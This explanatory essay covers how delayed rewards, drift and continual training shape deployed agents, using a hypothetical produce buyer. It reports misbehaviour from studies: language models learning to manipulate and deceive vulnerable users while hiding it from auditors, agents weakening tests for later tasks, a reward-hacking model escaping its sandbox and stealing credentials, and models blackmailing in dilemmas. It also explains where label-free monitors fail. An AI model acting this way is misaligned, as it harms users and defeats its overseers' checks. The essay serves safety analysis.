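The agent that corrects 30% lowers its price past $20 between weeks 13 and 14. But the results arriving then are for weeks when it charged $24, so it keeps cutting by $1.20 a week. The agent that corrects 10% has smaller swings, but its low points come about 49 weeks apart, and a trainer could easily mistake them for seasonal demand. The slowest agent never overshoots, and it stays within a dollar of the right price from week 36, while the 10% agent does so only from week 59.

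For a delay of d rounds, the limit for avoiding any overshoot is dᵈ/(d + 1)ᵈ⁺¹. With a ten-round delay, this is about 0.035, less than a quarter of the limit for settling.

Overshooting happens because the agent adds each correction to earlier ones whose effects it hasn't seen. The invented lender doesn't do this, since it calculates a new rate from scratch each time. If its results came ten rounds late, it would still settle at 28%, but take eleven times as long. A language model agent that continues training from its current weights is more like the pricing agent.

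Besides taking smaller steps, the trainer can make one correction and wait for its results before making another. In the example, a single $4 cut in week 11 would be exactly right. With noisy sales figures, however, it could be badly wrong, and the agent would miss any market change until the next review. The trainer can also subtract corrections already under way. If the latest report shows a price $4 too high and the agent has since cut it by $1.20, only $2.80 remains to be cut. This works if the trainer can predict each correction's effect. That is easy for prices, but it is much harder to predict how one training update will change the way a language model treats restaurants.

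### When changing people is the easiest way to earn reward

The changes described so far were accidental, but an agent could also learn to change its surroundings because doing so makes rewards easier to earn. A news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can increase its reward by predicting better or by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive like this "hidden" if the learner wouldn't discover it even with unlimited training, and "revealed" if it would.

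One of their tests is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but an agent that always cooperates earns more over time. The agent was supposed to care only about the current round and so defect. Cooperation represents giving up some reward now to cause a change that brings more later.

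With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents learned to cooperate, although the rewards were the same. An agent that cooperated in one round started the next in a better position, scored higher and got copied. Larger populations and more frequent copying made cooperation more common.

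An outer loop isn't always necessary. With Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, three of five agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. They usually repeated their last move, so most of their experience of cooperating came just after they had cooperated, when rewards were higher.

The researchers also simulated a news site where seeing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers returned more often if they liked what they saw. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further. In 20 trials, the extra change appeared only among recommenders above 60% accuracy, so a weak learner may pass a safety test that a stronger one would fail.

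Context swapping, a proposed remedy, rotates the agents through copies of the environment so that each agent's investment benefits the next one. It nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but didn't work on the simulated news site.

The wholesaler's trainer could create the same incentive without noticing, by training ten buyers on each day's profit and then keeping the one with the best quarter. The daily reward gives no credit for changing the customers, but selecting on the quarter's profit does.

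### People whose preferences change

The same problem arises when people's reactions supply the reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward depend on a person's state of mind, which the AI can influence. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. It turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If showing him nothing earns zero, then over H steps conspiracy theories earn

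−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

so they pay whenever there are more than two steps.

Using Bob's original preferences throughout would prevent this, but it has its own drawback. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wanted at the start may keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what the AI should maximise. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or made the AI so cautious that its only option in many situations was to do nothing.

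Those results are theoretical, but Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everybody else. At that rate, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

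The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how easily real people would fall for the same tactics. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is the closest case from a deployed product, but there is no evidence that it singled out vulnerable users.

### Whether delay makes the incentive stronger

How late a reward arrives doesn't by itself determine whether influence pays. What matters is how far the reward reaches, that is, which later consequences count towards an action. For example, the buyer could sell to a restaurant at a loss until it gives up its other suppliers. This costs $500 in the first month. After that the restaurant has nowhere else to go, and the buyer gains $200 a month by sending it worse produce. The reward for this plan depends on how many months count:

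- one month: −$500
- three months: −$100
- six months: +$500

The totals are the same whether the trainer receives them that evening or sixty days later. If each month is a separate episode and its reward covers only that month, the plan never earns the agent more reward, however late the reward arrives.

Delay strengthens the incentive when the trainer responds to it by counting more months. A longer outcome window is useful because it penalises the buyer for losing restaurant customers who leave slowly, but it also rewards the buyer for trapping them. If a human judges the agent, a later rating also gives the agent more time to change what that person wants.

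In other ways, delay makes the incentive harder to learn. Over six months, many unrelated events affect a restaurant's orders, so the agent needs more examples to discover that the plan works. If the trainer updates the agent often, a later version gets most of the gain.

Separate episodes don't fully remove the incentive if each month begins with the customers left from the month before. Suppose the trainer freezes the agent for sixty days while waiting for results. The same version then traps restaurants in the first month and profits from them in the second. Training credits that profit to whatever the agent did in the second month, which is likely to include trapping more restaurants. The Q-learning agents kept cooperating for much the same reason. So freezing the agent can expose an incentive that frequent updates would have kept hidden.

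Carroll and colleagues found that making rewards cover less time can create other incentives to influence people. For instance, the shopping assistant trained on immediate ratings had no reason to change customers' tastes, but it learned to mislead them about televisions.

### Agents that never start afresh

Many training environments limit this reach by resetting after every task, but a deployed agent usually has to work with the files, messages and mistakes it left behind. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) describes *No Reset* (Froger et al., 2026), an experiment that turned two established tests of agents, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks without resets. Agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable as earlier context and errors accumulated. The team then trained agents on whole sequences so that they could learn how early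 actions limit later ones. This made the agents more reliable, including on other kinds of task, without further training.

Other experiments support this. *HandsOffBench* (2026) tested agents on 32 everyday projects whose later stages depend on earlier ones. Agents did substantially worse on subtasks within a project than on the same subtasks in isolation. The best model completed 38.5% of the subtasks, and no model finished a whole project. In *CRONOS* (2026), robots trained with fewer resets did about as well on the first task in a sequence as robots trained with frequent resets. On the second task, one model succeeded 40% of the time after training with fewer resets, compared with 26% after training with frequent resets.

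But keeping all earlier work isn't always better. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) reset agents once in the middle of a long data analysis, which helped when their work so far was poor and hurt when it was good. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), all five agents made faster progress when they kept their files and notes between tasks, mostly because they reached a first working solution sooner, but their final results weren't consistently better. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains from a written memory depend heavily on the order of the tasks. The usual order often works as a hidden curriculum, so testing in that order can make an agent seem better at learning from experience than it is.

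Training across tasks also rewards an agent for how its actions affect later tasks. This gives it a reason to keep its files tidy, but also to make those tasks easier in ways nobody wants, such as weakening the tests that its next program must pass. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) deals with a related problem on phones. A full reset takes several minutes, so the system usually just returns to the home screen, and changed files can carry over into the next episode. Periodic full resets stop these changes from building up until the tasks become trivial, but they can't undo changes outside the phone, such as posts on social media.

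Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed agents should never stop learning, because the world keeps changing after training ends. Continual learning would help the buyer adapt to a new competitor. But with no resets, the buyer's past influence on customers could keep affecting the rewards it learns from.

A trainer can look for advantages an agent has created for itself by saving the environment halfway through a sequence and giving it to a second agent that did not work on the earlier tasks. If the second agent scores higher there than in a clean environment, the first agent left something useful behind, and the trainer can check whether it was a well-organised folder or a weakened test.

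### Telling the two kinds of change apart

A real market can't be saved and rerun with another agent, so the wholesaler's trainer has to set up comparisons in advance. Without them, the data may not show whether a competitor or the buyer caused a rise in departures.

One option is to hold out some regions, where staff or an older version of the agent keep doing the buying. Suppose the share of restaurants that leave in a quarter changes as follows:

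| | Before the new agent | After |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with the new agent | 2% | 10% |
| Held-out regions | 2% | 7% |

If the regions would have changed by the same amount without the agent, outside events account for five percentage points of the increase and the agent for three. With 400 restaurants in each group, the standard error of the agent's share is about 2.2 points, so the trainer would need roughly 860 per group for three points to equal two standard errors. Restaurants in the same region share local events, so the number needed is higher. The comparison also fails if the agent affects the held-out regions. For example, if a national competitor cuts its prices everywhere in response to the agent, the trainer will attribute the damage to outside events.

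Staggered updates avoid leaving any region out permanently. The trainer releases a new version in the north in week 1, in the east in week 5 and in the south in week 9. If departures rise in each region about ten weeks after its release, the update probably caused the rise, whereas a rise in every region in week 14 probably has an outside cause. Releasing the version everywhere at once would make the two explanations impossible to separate. The trainer also has to wait for the first version's results in the north before releasing another there, or the effects will overlap.

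Within a region, the trainer can keep a frozen older policy running for a random tenth of the restaurants. If only the new version's results get worse, the update caused the decline. If both get worse, conditions have changed for all the restaurants. The new version may have caused that change itself, since it buys for the other nine-tenths.

Running the same frozen policy in a held-out region helps separate the agent's own effects from outside events. Suppose the frozen policy earned $100 per delivery in both regions before the update. Afterwards, it earns $90 in the held-out region but $75 in the region where it runs alongside the new version. Outside events then explain $10 of the fall, and the new version's effect on the shared market explains the other $15. Comparing the two policies within the shared region would have missed this effect because it lowers the earnings of both.

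## Watching a deployed agent before its results are in

Comparing regions and policies can show whether the buyer or a competitor drove restaurants away, but only after the restaurants have left. Until then the buyer is in its blind period, when a deployed system is acting but nobody yet knows the outcomes of its actions. The trainer can still see what the buyer reads and orders, and which of its tools fail. These records reveal some problems within hours but can't reveal them all, so the trainer also has to limit how much the buyer can lose in the meantime.

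### How many actions come before the first bad result

Suppose the buyer makes 20 short deliveries a day, and results take 60 days. From the day the competitor opens, each short delivery loses $200 on average. Before the first contrary reward arrives, the buyer makes

20 × 60 = 1,200

short deliveries, at a cost of $240,000. The true figure would probably be higher, because stale rewards keep pushing the buyer towards more of them.

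Fixing the problem takes time too. *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts* (Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, 2024) studies a transaction system at the bank BGL BNP Paribas. Labels arrive after about 10 days, and a retrained model then goes through about 28 days of checks before it enters service. If the wholesaler's checks took as long, the buyer would make another 560 short deliveries unless somebody stopped it.

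### Measuring a change in the inputs

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether a model's current cases still resemble the ones it learned from. The analyst sorts the cases into bins and calculates

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of cases in bin i in the reference period and aᵢ is the share now. If cafés and restaurants each used to place half of the wholesaler's orders, and the split is now 60/40, then

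PSI = 0.1 · ln(0.6/0.5) − 0.1 · ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.10 means little change, and one above 0.25 means a significant change that requires action. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that banks use these thresholds without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, add that the index's origins and properties are poorly documented.

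The main problem is that the thresholds ignore the number of cases. Even if nothing has changed, chance differences give an average PSI of about

(B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

where B is the number of bins, and n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods. With ten bins and 100 cases in each period, the average is 0.18. The index would then pass 0.10 about five times in six, and 0.25 almost one time in five, with no real change at all. With 10,000 cases in each period the average is only 0.002. A move from 50/50 to 60/40 would then be unmistakable, but the custom would still class it as little change.

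PSI is also insensitive to changes in how often rare actions occur. If short deliveries double from 5% to 10% of all deliveries, the index is again only about 0.04. The trainer should therefore track the rate of each risky action directly.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

A change in inputs may be harmless. When hospitals sign up, for example, the wholesaler's order records change a great deal, but the buyer may still serve hospitals well. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes PRODEM, a system developed at Mastercard that is designed to estimate the harm itself. A second model receives the same inputs as the fraud model and learns to predict when the fraud model will be wrong. The second model can be larger and slower because it doesn't have to decide on payments as they happen.

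PRODEM was tested on two private datasets, each covering nine months. One contained more than 3 million card payments a month and the other about 5 million accounts a month. Fraud typically takes one to six months to confirm. The fraud model learned from the first two months, a second model learned from the fraud model's mistakes in the third, and the test ran for the remaining six. PRODEM raised an alarm when the estimated share of fraud caught, by value, fell by more than a quarter or estimated false positives rose by more than a quarter.

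| | Card payments | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mistakes that were real | 66% | 68% |
| Real mistakes that it predicted | 64% | 65% |
| The same two measures, using the fraud model's own uncertainty | 51%, 48% | 45%, 49% |
| First alarm from PRODEM | Test month 4 | Test month 4 |
| First alarm from other methods | Month 5 or 6 | Month 5 or 6 |
| Rise in false positives, actual and estimated | 201%, 170% | 173%, 144% |
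| Fall in share of fraud value caught, actual and estimated | 56%, 34% | 32%, 51% |

An extra month of warning is valuable, but the test was easier than real use. The second model was deployed in the fourth month with a full set of labels from the third, though in real use many of those labels would not have arrived yet. Calculating the share of fraud value caught also requires the total value of actual fraud, which nobody knows during the blind period. And because both fraud models got much worse, the test provides little evidence of how often PRODEM would raise an alarm about a model that was still performing well.

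The wholesaler's trainer could build a similar model from past quarters. If short deliveries to hotels had often gone wrong, the model would raise an alarm when the buyer started making more of them. But it could not detect that a new competitor had made cafés less patient.

### What no monitor can detect without outcomes

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tests this weakness on a public dataset of 590,540 online payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. A simple fraud model learned from the first 30 days. Three kinds of monitor then tracked its scores, its 52 inputs and its uncertainty over five later periods, without using labels. The experiment introduced three artificial changes:

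| Change | Periods in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|
| Random noise in three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in the inputs, and wrong labels on 3% to 30% of payments | 5 of 5 |
| Same inputs, but frauds relabelled as legitimate until the fraud rate was 0.2% | 0 of 5 |

The successful detections were easy because the noise raised the PSI of the inputs to between 12.9 and 15.1, more than fifty times the usual threshold. A change counted as detected when the monitoring score was lower than it would have been for the same period without the change, a comparison that nobody can make in practice.

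The failure was inevitable, and a short proof shows why. Before any outcomes arrive, a monitor has only the situations x₁, …, xₙ and the agent's actions a₁, …, aₙ. If the cases are independent, the probability of a particular record is

P(x₁)π(a₁ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ)π(aₙ | xₙ)

where π is the policy. Now suppose that P(y | x, a), the link from action to outcome, changes while P(x) and π stay the same. The link doesn't appear in the product, so every possible record is exactly as likely as before. Whether the monitor raises an alarm depends only on the record, so the chance of an alarm is also the same. A monitor that catches the change 90% of the time must therefore raise a false alarm 90% of the time when nothing has changed.

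The thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) likewise concludes that this kind of drift can't be identified without labels. Methods that don't use labels have to make assumptions about the change. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) offers an alarm that ignores harmless shifts, but its guarantee holds only for certain kinds of change. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) estimates performance by linking new cases to earlier ones step by step, which works for gradual shifts. Neither method's assumptions hold when a competitor opens overnight and the order records stay the same.

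The proof assumes that outcomes don't affect later situations, which is roughly true of card payments. But restaurants that leave the wholesaler stop ordering, so the buyer's inputs do eventually change, though only after the wholesaler has lost those customers.

A trainer can at least prepare for a change that no monitor will catch. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) builds a simulated copy of a dataset, then strengthens or weakens one causal link at a time until the model's performance becomes unacceptable. The size of that change is called the breaking point. Short deliveries stop being worthwhile at a 6% departure rate, so that is their breaking point. The trainer knows before deployment which outcome to check first and how much it can change before performance becomes unacceptable.

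### When a late alarm does harm

A trainer could instead wait until late labels show more mistakes and then retrain. *When to Retrain* (2026) notes that researchers studying drift detectors often assume an alarm should trigger an update immediately, and usually ignore the time before the new model is in use.

That assumption can make a model worse when labels arrive late. In *Machine Learning (In) Security*, Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020) trained a model to recognise malicious Android apps and kept updating it as labels arrived, both with and without a drift detector. The drift detector made the model much better at finding malware when labels were immediate. When labels came just one day late, precision with the drift detector fell by half, and the model did better overall without it. By the time the drift detector reacted, the pattern in the labelled data was out of date, so the updated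 model missed more of the new malware.

Newer evidence is less discouraging. Botacin and Gomes (2024), in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, divided a stream of Android apps into 250 periods and counted each malicious app once for every period in which it went undetected. With immediate labels, retraining after each alarm cut this total by about half. The benefit shrank as labels took longer to arrive, and disappeared when the delay exceeded 81 periods for one detector and 61 for another. Using temporary labels from a second classifier until the real ones arrived reduced the total by about 30% on average.

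The two studies probably disagree because they used different comparisons. Ceschin and colleagues compared the detector with a model that kept learning steadily from late labels, while Botacin and Gomes compared it with one that never learned anything new. So late labels can be better than none, even if reacting to them abruptly is worse than updating steadily.

At the bank, alarms remained useful despite the delays. One detector gave better results with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule did with 136. But Simonetto and colleagues found that evaluations without delays overstated by up to 39.86% how well detectors limit the decline, and favoured a different detector. On an electricity price dataset with the same 38-day total delay, no retraining schedule did better than never retraining the original model.

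For the buyer, a late alarm is a good reason to stop making short deliveries, and stopping takes effect the same day. Retraining can wait until the trainer has checked that the change is still there.

### What to track

Each of the following signals covers something that the others miss:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as customers, stock and quotes | New kinds of customer, broken data feeds | Familiar customers who react differently |
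| Action mix, such as short deliveries and choice of supplier | An update that changed the buyer's behaviour | Old habits that no longer work |
| Tool errors and retries | A supplier's redesigned price page, failed orders | Wrong orders that go through |
| Complaints and staff overrides | Problems that people notice | Customers who leave silently |
| Early results for each week's deliveries | Changed reactions, after the first departures | Customers who leave slowly |

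A fraud model's inputs are already numbers in fixed columns, but the buyer reads text, so the trainer first has to turn that text into numbers, such as the share of quotes from each supplier. These numbers should come from the wholesaler's own logs rather than the buyer's notes, because training could change what the buyer writes.

The signals are more informative together. If the action mix changes but the inputs don't, the most likely cause is an update to the buyer or its software. Early results should be compared with the results expected at the same age, calculated from the maturity curve. For example, two weeks after a batch of 140 short deliveries, 39% of the eventual departures have shown up. By then, about one restaurant would have left at the old rate of 2%, and five or six at the new rate of 10%.

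Daily checks give chance many opportunities to cause a false alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* suggests sequential tests, which stay valid however often somebody looks, although its own experiment used fixed thresholds. For the buyer, the trainer could start with the number 1 and update it after each short delivery's result:

- multiply by 0.10/0.02 = 5 if the restaurant left;
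- multiply by 0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.92 if it stayed.

If the departure rate is still 2%, the chance that this number ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the rate has risen to 10%, the number reaches 100 after about sixty results on average. During a long period with few departures, the number shrinks almost to zero and would then respond slowly to a rise in the rate, so the trainer should restart it each week. With weekly restarts, there is at most about one false alarm every two years on average.

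### Paying for a few early answers

Some or all of the sixty results can be early signs of the final outcome. Staff could pick four of each day's 20 short deliveries at random, phone those restaurants a week later and ask whether they have started buying elsewhere. If the answers are reliable, staff would have sixty results within 22 days of the competitor's opening. Waiting for final outcomes would take 63 days, and in the extra 41 days the buyer would make 820 more short deliveries and lose another $164,000.

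The calls also have to continue when nothing is wrong. At $50 each, they cost $73,000 a year, so they pay for themselves if a change this harmful happens at least about once every two years. A friendly call may itself persuade a restaurant to stay, so the trainer should later compare the restaurants that got calls with those that didn't.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* proposes checking true outcomes at intervals of less than 30 days, instead of waiting 120 to 180 days for payment labels to mature. The 30-day limit comes from an assumed rate at which evidence loses value, so another business would need its own figure.

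### Limiting what the buyer can stake

Let r be the number of risky actions a day, D the delay in days, m the number of results needed for an alarm and ℓ the loss per action. The expected loss before the alarm is about

ℓ(rD + m)

The buyer's loss is $200 × (1,200 + 60) = $252,000. Suppose the trainer lets at most 100 short deliveries await results at once. The buyer can then make about 1.7 a day. Results accumulate more slowly, so the alarm comes after 96 days instead of 63, but the loss falls to $200 × (100 + 60) = $32,000.

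Before the competitor opened, each short delivery gained the wholesaler $200, so a limit that cut 18 of them a day would have cost it about $3,700 daily. On average, a limit this tight pays for itself only if harmful changes come more often than about once every two months. It is better to treat the limit as insurance and base it on how much the business can afford to lose.

If customers differ in size, the trainer should cap the total business at risk as well as the number of actions. The trainer should also forbid a second short delivery to any restaurant until the result of the first is known. That rule also makes it easier to tell which delivery drove a customer away.

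### When to go back to an older policy

The right response depends on the cause, so the trainer should write the rules before deployment:

- If tool errors or impossible inputs increase, stop training on the affected data and give those orders to staff until the feed works again.
- If the action mix changes straight after an update but the inputs don't, restore the previous version the same day.
- If early results get worse for the new version but not for a frozen older version running alongside it, restore the older one.
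- If results get worse for both, switch off short deliveries and cover every account. The older version is no safer, because it also learned in the old market.

Experiments give such rules only mixed support. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, every retrained model must pass a two-stage trial. If the system returns to an older model because of corrupted data, it normally blocks retraining until the data recover. If it returns because the new model performed badly, a serious enough decline can override the block. On the stream designed to test corrupted data, the system returned to older models but scored below methods that simply retrained. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than for one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved results on 11 of 13 streams.

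A faulty update to the buyer would cost far more than one bad order, so a trial is probably worth more to the wholesaler. But the trial can't measure the effect on customers until the results arrive. In its first days, it can reveal only broken tools and strange orders, and a full trial would take more than sixty days.

Restoring an older version doesn't undo what the newer one did. The older version takes over the newer one's stock, supplier contracts, remaining customers and notebook. The trainer should restore an earlier copy of the notebook too, or the older version may read in it that short deliveries are harmless and go back to making them.

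## Testing what the agent has learned

The short deliveries may continue even after the trainer restores an older version of the buyer and cleans up its notebook. The remedy depends on what the buyer learned in April. New figures will fix the problem if the buyer is trying to maximise long-term profit but using old figures. If training taught it to do something else, it can read the new figures and carry on as before.

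### Four explanations for one short delivery

Suppose the buyer sends a small café an incomplete order in June. It may have the right goal but assume that only 2% of such customers will leave, as in April. It may be trying to raise an early signal, such as next week's orders, regardless of what happens later. It may be following a rule, such as short-shipping small customers, that worked in April because they had no other supplier. Or it may have learned to record incomplete deliveries as complete, so that staff never connect a lost customer with a shortage.

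| What the buyer learned | Test | Result if this is the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| To maximise long-term profit, with April's facts | Supply current facts: 10% of short-shipped restaurants now leave, and each is worth $5,000 | It pays $300 to cover the shortage, because a short delivery now costs $500 on average |
| To raise next week's orders | Break the link between signal and outcome: let it offer a discount that raises the next order but, according to its records, drives customers away | It offers the discount anyway |
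| To short-ship small customers | Swap the world: small customers now have a competitor next door, large ones have no other supplier, and the buyer knows both facts | It keeps short-shipping the small customers |
| To make the delivery records look good | Change what staff measure: rewards now depend on receipts that the restaurants sign | It stops altering the records and may try to influence the receipts |

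The trainer can run these tests on a frozen copy of the buyer in a simulator, where a bad order costs nothing.

The new figures in the first row could change the buyer's behaviour for the wrong reason, because a language model may become cautious whenever departures are mentioned. The trainer should therefore also tell another copy that only 2% of restaurants leave. Short deliveries are profitable at that rate, so a buyer that maximises profit should go back to making them, while one that has merely become cautious will cover the shortage in both cases.

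The buyer also needs current facts about the swapped world. Otherwise, a buyer with the right goal but old information would make the same mistake as one that follows the small-customer rule.

The trainer can also change the measurement to test whether a buyer has learned to influence its raters, by bringing in a rater it has never met. In every test, the trainer should first check that the buyer can carry out the right action when told to. The agents in SMB Bench often identified a problem without changing their orders, and that failure is weak evidence about their goals.

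### The origin of the idea

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging monsters on the way.

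This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent under new conditions competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. The reward was correct throughout, but in training, running right had always earned the same points as reaching the coin.

The agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall behind the coin. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 attempts that got that far. If it stopped at the wall 3% of the time on average, the chance of seeing no stops in 114 attempts would be about 3%. Yet the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so a trainer who inspected only the critic would have wrongly concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

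In another game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so more keys meant more reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Of the games, this one is most like a buyer that pursues next week's orders.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from a malfunction. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if the agent were only reacting to what is in front of it. In a small grid world, a path to the wrong square was about eight million times as probable if the agent was pursuing a goal. A path imitating an agent that had strayed from its memorised route was more probable if the agent was only reacting. The method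 requires a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, and nobody could realistically draw these up for a language model.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Their definition requires that the feedback in training was correct, that the system could do the intended task in the new conditions, and that its behaviour fits some other goal. A goal in this sense only describes behaviour, so the system doesn't need to represent it internally.

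In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow an expert who knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order. The agent followed this partner and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe each penalty. This matches the table's prediction for a buyer with the wrong goal, whose behaviour doesn't change when it receives current facts.

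Scores in such tests need a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent trained with the coin on the right got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference could come from the standard agent avoiding monsters and lava better. Similarly, a buyer that short-ships every restaurant once will still keep 90% of them after the competitor opens, so the trainer should compare it with a buyer that ignores customers.

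### What language models learn from reward

Agents that play video games from pixels can't read a memo, so these results apply to the buyer only by analogy. But Shah and colleagues found a mild case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. They gave it ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, in which the model asks the user for each value before answering. When they then asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", even though the prompt had told it to answer once it knew every value.

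More recent experiments train language models on rewards. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turns a set of classic safety puzzles into text tasks, each with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Even before training, models scored well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden measure. Training on the visible reward widened the gap in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models could already find a rewarding strategy, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. Prompts to explore and finer credit assignment didn't solve the problem. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes another study in which language models learned to exploit loopholes in their rewards.

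Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which learns to cheat on its training tasks may also start to misbehave in other ways. In a larger experiment, Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that it knew the model could cheat. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

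Yet the trained model appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader or when misbehaviour would earn no reward. The researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current task. It therefore resembles the buyer in the last row of the table. Such a buyer could easily pass tests run only on ordinary mornings, with no visible measure to manipulate.

The models in these experiments earned reward for something their trainers never wanted, whereas the buyer's stale rewards came from short deliveries that were legitimately profitable in April. None of this work shows whether a model that keeps earning stale rewards also starts to misbehave elsewhere. I expect less of this from stale rewards than from rewards for cheating, because the short deliveries don't teach the buyer to deceive anyone.

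Better habits can spread as well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of them. They then fine-tuned copies of it on different kinds of example:

| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
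| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| The same kind, with almost three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own, with one twenty-eighth as much text as in the row above | about 1% |

The advice resembled the test least, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its written principles, the rate was 19%.

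Rewarding outcomes can't distinguish good actions from good reasons. One buyer might cover a shortage because the restaurant would otherwise leave, and another because it always covers Tuesday's orders. If both earn the same profit, training reinforces both lines of reasoning equally. The trainer could add examples that explain why customers are worth keeping and when they aren't. Most of the comparisons by Kutasov and colleagues used written examples rather than rewards, though they report similar effects with rewards. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

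The same work gives a reason to keep the four tests out of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. If the wholesaler's trainer rewards the buyer for refusing the harmful discount, the discount test will no longer show whether the buyer pursues early signals.

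### Whether delay and drift raise the risk

The argument that late rewards in a changing world make a wrong goal more dangerous has four premises:

1. Rewards from the old world fit several goals.
2. When the world changes, those goals call for different actions.
3. The rewards that would correct a wrong goal arrive late.
4. The agent keeps acting in the meantime.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a version of the opening premise. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training situations in which the right goal and a wrong one conflict. Real training ends somewhere near the best possible average reward, say within ε of it. If

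α ≤ ε

then training can produce an agent that fully pursues the wrong goal. Such an agent loses nothing where the goals agree and at most 1 where they conflict, so its average loss is no more than α, which is within the tolerance. After deployment, if a share β of situations are conflicts in which the wrong goal can cost more than C, the average loss can exceed βC. With α = 2%, ε = 5%, β = 90% and C = 0.5, the agent loses at most 0.02 in training and can lose more than 0.45 afterwards. The theorem shows that this can happen, not how often it does.

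Late results probably increase ε, because the trainer has fewer of them. Suppose that in April 5% of the buyer's shortages affect restaurants near another wholesaler, and 10% of those restaurants leave after a short delivery. Each short delivery to them loses an average of $200, which is $10 per shortage across all customers. Departures are rare and expensive, so profits vary widely by chance. For the $10 to equal two standard errors, the trainer would need about 42,000 shortages under each policy, or nearly six years at 20 a day. If the trainer knew to examine the restaurants near the other wholesaler separately, 225 short deliveries to them would be enough.

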